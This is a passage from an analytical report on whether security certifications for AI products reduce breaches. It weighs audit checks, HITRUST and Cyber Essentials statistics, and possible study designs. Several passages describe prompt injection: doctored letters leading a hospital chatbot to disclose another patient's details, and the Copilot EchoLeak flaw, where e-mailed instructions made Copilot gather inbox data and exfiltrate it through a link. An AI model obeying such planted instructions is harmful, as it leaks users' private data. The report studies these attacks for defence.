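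The scope of a certificate could also have mattered. LiteLLM reported that its cloud service and official Docker image, a ready-packaged version of the software, were unaffected. A certificate that covered only the cloud service could have been completely accurate without applying to the package that people downloaded from PyPI.

A rigorous audit would probably have made the attack harder, but would not have ruled it out. Better supervision of auditors addresses unsound certificates, but malicious packages need a different remedy. The chatbot supplier would have been safer if it had kept to a fixed version of LiteLLM and waited a few days before installing a new one, whatever certificates LiteLLM had.

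### Checks that would expose a bad assessor

A copied report looks normal until someone compares it with another, and peer reviewers often looked at just one SOC 2 file per firm. In May 2026, the AICPA told them that this is often insufficient. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), if a firm's timelines look unreasonably short or there are other signs of risk, the reviewer may compare about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners. Engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards.

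A sample of five reports is enough to catch a firm that copies all of them, but it may miss a firm that copies only some. Suppose half of a firm's reports come from one template with ready-made results. The chance that a random five include at least two of these is 81%. If the share is a fifth, the chance falls to 26%. DeepDelver's text search covered all 494 reports, and a supervisor with access to every report could do the same in an afternoon. The AICPA has no archive of SOC 2 reports because they are confidential. HITRUST and AIUC receive the work behind every certificate they issue, so they are much better placed to make the comparison.

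Repeating a sample of the tests would catch a different failure, where the report is original but the assessor never did the work. Accreditation bodies come fairly close to this when they watch an audit, although an auditor who knows that UKAS is watching will presumably take more care than usual. In the AICPA's enhanced oversight programme, an expert checks a peer reviewer's conclusions on a particular engagement, but the check relies on the firm's files, which could be invented.

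The easiest check is to search public registers. A hospital can look up an accredited ISO certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database, and an American accounting firm's licence with the state that issued it. This exposes a forged certificate or an unlicensed auditor, but not a licensed auditor who approves whatever a client submits.

| Check | Accredited ISO certificate | SOC 2 report | HITRUST | AIUC-1 |
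|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone outside the audit firm review each result before issue? | No | No | Yes, HITRUST | Yes, AIUC |
| Does anyone compare reports on different clients? | The accreditation body can, from the files it samples | Since May 2026, if the peer reviewer sees signs of risk | HITRUST could, for all of them | AIUC could, for all of them |
| Does anyone repeat or watch the tests? | The accreditation body watches some audits | Peer reviewers normally rely on the firm's files | HITRUST reviews some of the evidence | AIUC repeats its own attack tests every quarter; no outsider repeats them |
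| What can the public look up? | Certificates, in IAF CertSearch | The firm's licence and some peer review results, but not the report | Approved assessors | The trustmark, if the company is on the Cloud Security Alliance's registry |

The hospital can do some of this itself. It buys from many suppliers and probably has many SOC 2 reports, so it can pick two by the same auditor and compare their test results. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with the company that supplied the compliance software, how many clients the auditor takes on each year, and at what stage the auditor first sees the evidence.

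IANS, a security research firm, also advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published security claims at random and check that the evidence exists. A hospital could ask its chatbot supplier to do this while the hospital watches. DeepDelver alleges that more than half of the measures on one client's public security page were never in place. If half are missing, five random picks have a 97% chance of including at least one missing measure.

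## Whether certified systems suffer fewer security failures

Nobody seems to have compared leaks from certified and uncertified AI systems, though a hospital that insists on a certificate presumably expects fewer leaks. The existing evidence is one certifier's own breach rate, some studies of older schemes, and a few failures in certified products.

### HITRUST's 99.62%

According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of certified environments did not report a breach in 2025. The figure was 99.36% in both 2022 and 2023, and 99.41% in 2024.

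An environment here means the systems within a certificate's scope. HITRUST says in its FAQ that it certifies systems rather than companies, and that many customers hold several certificates for different parts of the business. A company could therefore have a large breach in an uncertified system and still count as breach-free.

The trust report doesn't define "breach". HITRUST's rules for certificate holders contain two definitions that might apply. A data breach is unauthorised access to sensitive data, or disclosure of it, that compromises its privacy or security. A security event is broader and includes anything that calls the holder's compliance into question. Holders must report either once they have confirmed it, or once an investigation has been open for 60 days.

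HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways, and each can miss some:

- Holders have a contractual duty to report them. But a holder that reports a breach may lose its certificate, and it can't report one that it never noticed.
- Assessors ask about breaches at the interim assessment. Only the r2 has one, and about a third of active certificates at the end of 2025 were e1s or i1s. The assessor asks management only about breaches that the law required it to report to a federal or state agency.
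- HITRUST's staff monitor public sources, which helps only if the breach has become public.

Unnoticed breaches are a particular worry with AI. If a doctored letter makes the hospital chatbot add another patient's details to an answer, nobody has broken in and the database records an ordinary search. The nurse reading the answer might ignore the extra details.

HITRUST publishes neither the number of certified environments nor the number of breaches, so a rate of 0.38% could mean 4 breaches in about 1,000 environments or 19 in 5,000. With 1,000 environments a year, breaches would have fallen from about six to about four since 2024. That drop could easily be chance, though HITRUST attributes the improvement to the programme's design. A change of this size would need roughly 8,500 environments in each year to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

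The report also omits how many certificates included the AI part and whether any of those environments had a breach. It still promotes the AI certification as using "the same proven methodology". If there were few such certificates, even a perfect record would prove little so far. For example, if 100 chatbots held one for a year and none reported a breach, the formula for attack tests shows that their true breach rate could still be as high as 3%, about eight times the rate for the whole programme.

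### Why the comparison with 40% fails

HITRUST compares its figure with four surveys, from the British government, the accounting firm KPMG, the pollster Talker Research and the insurer Munich Re. It concludes that its kind of assurance "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". The table uses HITRUST's own descriptions of the surveys.

| Source | Share with a breach | Whose breaches | What counted | Period |
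|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | 0.38% | Certified environments | A reported breach in that environment | 2025 |
| British government, 2025 | 43% | UK businesses | A breach or an attack | 12 months |
| KPMG, 2024 | 40% | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | An attack that led to a breach | "Recent" |
| Talker Research, 2025 | 43% | Companies of American executives and security managers | A data breach | Not given |
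| Munich Re, 2024 | 47% | Companies interviewed | A cybersecurity breach | Not given |

A HITRUST summary sheet uses "more than 40%" of organisations as its comparison. The only source is the Munich Re survey, and HITRUST does not say what period the answers cover. Companies that had a breach at any time in the past ten years might well have answered yes.

The difference in units is enough to produce a large gap by itself. Suppose a company runs ten systems, each with the same independent chance *q* of a breach in a year. If 40% of such companies have at least one breach a year, then:

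1 − (1 − *q*)^10 = 0.40, which gives *q* = 1 − 0.6^(1/10), or about 5%

A certifier that counted one system per company would report a rate of 5%, even though its certificates had no effect at all.

The comparison depends just as much on definitions. The British survey counts attacks as well as breaches, so a phishing e-mail that nobody answered can put a company among the 43%. Another British survey, cited by the compliance firm GRC Solutions, found that 82% of medium and large businesses had an incident in the past year. If HITRUST had used that figure instead, its programme would have looked about twice as good.

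The certified companies are also unusual in that they had the money and staff to prepare for an assessment, and they passed it. HITRUST's count excludes suppliers with poor security that tried and failed. Many of the certified companies would probably have had few breaches even without the certificate.

Under-reporting can't plausibly explain the whole gap between HITRUST's breach rate and 40%, because certificate holders would have to hide or miss more than 99 breaches in every 100. Reported breaches in certified environments seem to be rare, but we can't tell how rare they are in similar uncertified environments, because nobody has counted breaches there in the same way.

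HITRUST's comparison within health care is better in this respect, because American health organisations must report to the government any breach that affects 500 or more people, whether or not they are certified. The government published 710 such breaches in 2025. HITRUST checked the 50 largest and found that none had occurred in a certified environment.

The strength of this evidence depends on how common certificates are. If certified environments made up 1% of the places where such a breach could happen, and certification did nothing, there would still be a 61% chance that all 50 happened elsewhere. If they made up 5%, the chance would be only 8%, and the result would be some evidence that certified environments are breached less often. HITRUST could strengthen the comparison by checking all 710 and publishing an estimate of the certified share.

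### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

There is better evidence on Britain's Cyber Essentials, which shares its name with Singapore's mark. It covers five basic safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. An assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems for the Plus version.

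The evidence comes from insurance claims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in its *Annual Review 2022* (2022) that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a claim. It reported 80% fewer claims a year later, and 92% fewer in its *Annual Review 2024* (2024).

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) explains that the 80% figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This comparison is much fairer than HITRUST's because an insurer counts claims in both groups by the same rules, and a company with a loss has a reason to report it.

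However, the published figures omit the numbers of policies and claims, so outsiders can't judge how much of the rise from 60% to 92% is chance. They also don't seem to adjust for differences in size or industry. About 31% of Britain's large businesses had a certificate, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified. Those organisations may well have been more careful to begin with.

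The insurance could also distort the result. Certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get a free policy that pays up to £25,000, but some certified firms told Pye Tait that they already had a larger one. If the claims figures come from the free policy, they could miss serious attacks on these firms, which would presumably claim on their larger policy instead. Uncertified firms would have had to pay for the same cover, and may have done so because they expected trouble.

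When Pye Tait asked organisations for their main reason for first becoming certified, 35% said that government contracts required it. This weakens the self-selection argument, since a firm that certifies because it has to isn't obviously more careful than its competitors.

Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It decided against measuring breaches directly because attacks may be infrequent and companies may not want to disclose them. Most holders (82%) were confident that the safeguards protected them against common threats. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, and Pye Tait suggests they were probably overconfident. Holders also thought they would very likely have introduced the safeguards without the scheme, which, if true, means that certification itself changed little.

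In a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK minister Feryal Clark cited the 92% as proof that the scheme works. She added that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. But in the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of the holders who were asked about this and answered had noticed such a reduction, while 35% had not and 57% couldn't tell.

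Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some losses, since switching on updates and closing unused accounts stops many common attacks. The true effect is likely to be smaller than 92%. The benefit should extend to the servers and staff accounts around the hospital chatbot, which attackers target in the usual ways, but not to doctored letters. None of the five safeguards checks the text a language model reads, and software updates don't remove prompt injection as they do ordinary vulnerabilities.

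### ISO/IEC 27001 and the stock market

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 tends to measure how companies perform rather than how often attackers breach their systems. In *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, Deane and colleagues (2019) studied 111 public announcements of certification. They compared how each company's shares moved around the announcement with an estimate of how they would have moved with the rest of the market. The shares did better than estimated by a statistically significant margin, which varied with the company's industry, its size and the date.

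Investors evidently like these certificates, but they could have good reasons unrelated to attacks. A certificate helps a company win contracts, and that prospect alone can raise its share price. Companies also choose when to announce good news, and sometimes announce several things together. The sample excludes companies without listed shares, such as the ten-person chatbot supplier.

Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 organisations about why they adopted ISO/IEC 27001, what effects they experienced and what obstacles they met. Managers can describe effects that a share price wouldn't reflect, such as clearer responsibilities. But people who spent a year preparing for an audit have a reason to believe it was worthwhile, and a survey of adopters has no uncertified group to compare them with.

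Neither study shows whether certified companies have fewer breaches, so neither can be used to estimate whether certifying AI systems would reduce breaches. Certification might well affect the share prices of AI companies as it did those of the companies studied, because an AI certificate also helps to win contracts.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Individual failures can at least show what a certificate failed to prevent. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful case because it works much like the hospital chatbot. It uses language models to answer questions from a company's e-mails and documents, some of which come from outsiders. The flaw known as EchoLeak, officially CVE-2025-32711, let an attacker exploit this through prompt injection. The dates overlap with those of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate:

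- February 2024: A researcher finds an earlier flaw, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. Instructions in an e-mail make Copilot collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which sends it to the attacker if the user clicks. Microsoft fixes this in July.
- January 2025: The security firm Aim Labs reports EchoLeak to Microsoft, according to Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.
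- 25 March 2025: Microsoft announces the certificate, which covers Copilot and Copilot Chat (Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). The certification body is Mastermind, which has accreditation.
- May 2025: Microsoft fixes EchoLeak on its own servers, as Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports.
- June 2025: Microsoft publishes an advisory. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no sign that attackers had used the flaw.
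- March 2026: Copilot passes another audit (Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* (2026)).

When Microsoft announced the certificate, it had known about EchoLeak for at least seven weeks and hadn't yet fixed it. EchoLeak was also worse than the 2024 flaw, because the victim didn't have to click on anything.

The certificate can still be true. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says it confirms that the company has a suitable framework for managing AI risks. None of the standard's controls deals specifically with prompt injection, though those on testing, monitoring and event logs might have helped indirectly. Vaiti (2025) explains in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* that Microsoft matched every Annex A control to its own practices. Some of those practices may well address prompt injection, but Annex A didn't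 require Microsoft to include any that did.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. This is consistent with what the auditors were checking, even though a critical flaw had been found shortly before. Microsoft received a report, investigated it and repaired the product before anyone is known to have exploited the flaw, which is roughly what a good management system should achieve. But a similar attack had worked a year earlier, and a hospital might have preferred an auditor who asked why it worked again.

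Breach counts can also miss vulnerabilities like EchoLeak. As far as anyone knows, no customer lost data through it, so Copilot would probably have been breach-free in 2025 in a count like HITRUST's.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, whose maker advertised both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, did more harm. Two or even twenty such cases can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many certified AI products exist or how many have undiscovered flaws. Researchers also attack famous products more than obscure ones, and famous products are more likely to be certified. A list of known flaws could therefore make certified products look less safe than uncertified ones even if the certified ones were safer.

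### Conformity without assurance

If an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while its product has a serious flaw, an auditor could usefully record conformity and product flaws separately. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and driverless cars.

The assessment uses 159 questions drawn from clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. Fixed rules first convert the assessor's answers into ordinary audit findings, such as "conformity" or "major nonconformity". The assessor also scores the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including how well the organisation monitors it, improves it and coordinates it across the system. Each finding is then assigned to the organisation's management or to a part of the system, such as the sensors, the decision software or the people supervising it.

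Surve and colleagues tried this on the records of an invented robot company. The company conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%. But only 49 of those 143, or 34.3%, averaged at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination, which the researchers call high assurance. With other reasonable cut-offs and averages, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The company had good emergency stops, for example, but didn't monitor how its AI models performed in use. It had also left the network that carried stop commands out of the audit's scope.

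The researchers wrote the company's records and chose the thresholds, so these percentages aren't an estimate for real companies. High assurance also doesn't mean that a system is secure, because it still rests on management records. The researchers say the method doesn't measure how easily someone could attack the system.

They then applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The researchers could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities.

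Two of the 50, Cruise's poor communication about the accident and the taxi's decision to pull over, count as major nonconformities. The extra information shows that the first calls for changes in management and the second for changes to the control software, which a plain list of nonconformities wouldn't make clear.

The Cruise results can't show that an audit would have prevented the accident. Investigators write about what went wrong, so nearly every answer was bound to be negative, and the researchers knew the outcome when they did the scoring. The accident also wasn't an attack. A better test would have assessors score many companies in advance, without seeing each other's scores, and then see which ones had failures.

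### A study that could settle the question

Part of the data for such a study already exists. Anyone can look up Cyber Essentials certificates in a public register, as SureCloud notes, and accredited ISO certificates in IAF CertSearch. Researchers would have to link these certificates to breach reports made to governments, insurance claims and hospitals' own incident records.

The unit of analysis should be one deployed AI system over one year. For the chatbot, the record would need the model version, the tools it can use, the certificate's type and scope, and the dates on which the certificate was valid. Current registers rarely include this much detail. The researchers would also have to define a failure in advance, such as disclosing a patient's data to someone with no right to see it, and record whether each failure came through the AI.

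Reports of leaks should come from hospitals or insurers where possible, rather than from suppliers. A supplier with good logs will notice more leaks than one with no logs, so if suppliers reported their own, certification could appear to increase the number of leaks.

Finding a fair comparison group is harder. Researchers could match each certified chatbot with an uncertified one of similar size, age, data and number of users, but they can't match on how much the supplier cares about security. There are two ways to reduce that problem:

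- Compare suppliers that narrowly passed an assessment with those that narrowly failed. With HITRUST's pass mark of 83, a supplier on 84 is probably much like one on 82, apart from the certificate. HITRUST already has the scores, although somebody else would have to track leaks at the suppliers that failed. This would isolate the effect of holding the certificate, since both groups had done the preparation.
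- Choose by lot. A group of hospitals could pay for a random half of its uncertified suppliers to go through certification this year, and for the rest to do so later. Any large difference in the meantime would then probably be due to certification, including the work of preparing for it.

The main practical obstacle is that serious leaks are rare. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly failure rates in the two groups, the number of systems needed in each group is roughly:

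*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 2% of uncertified chatbots leaked data each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 chatbots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If certification halved the rate from 0.76% to HITRUST's 0.38%, the study would need about 6,200 in each group. There may not yet be that many certified AI systems of any one kind, so the study would have to run for several years or combine several schemes.

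A smaller experiment could start sooner. Independent testers could attack 50 certified and 50 uncertified chatbots with the same new set of doctored letters, without knowing which were certified. This would measure weaknesses rather than actual leaks, and self-selection would still be a problem. But an attack that succeeds one time in twenty is far easier to count than a leak that happens once in several hundred years of use. If the certified chatbots did no better, their suppliers would need to explain why.
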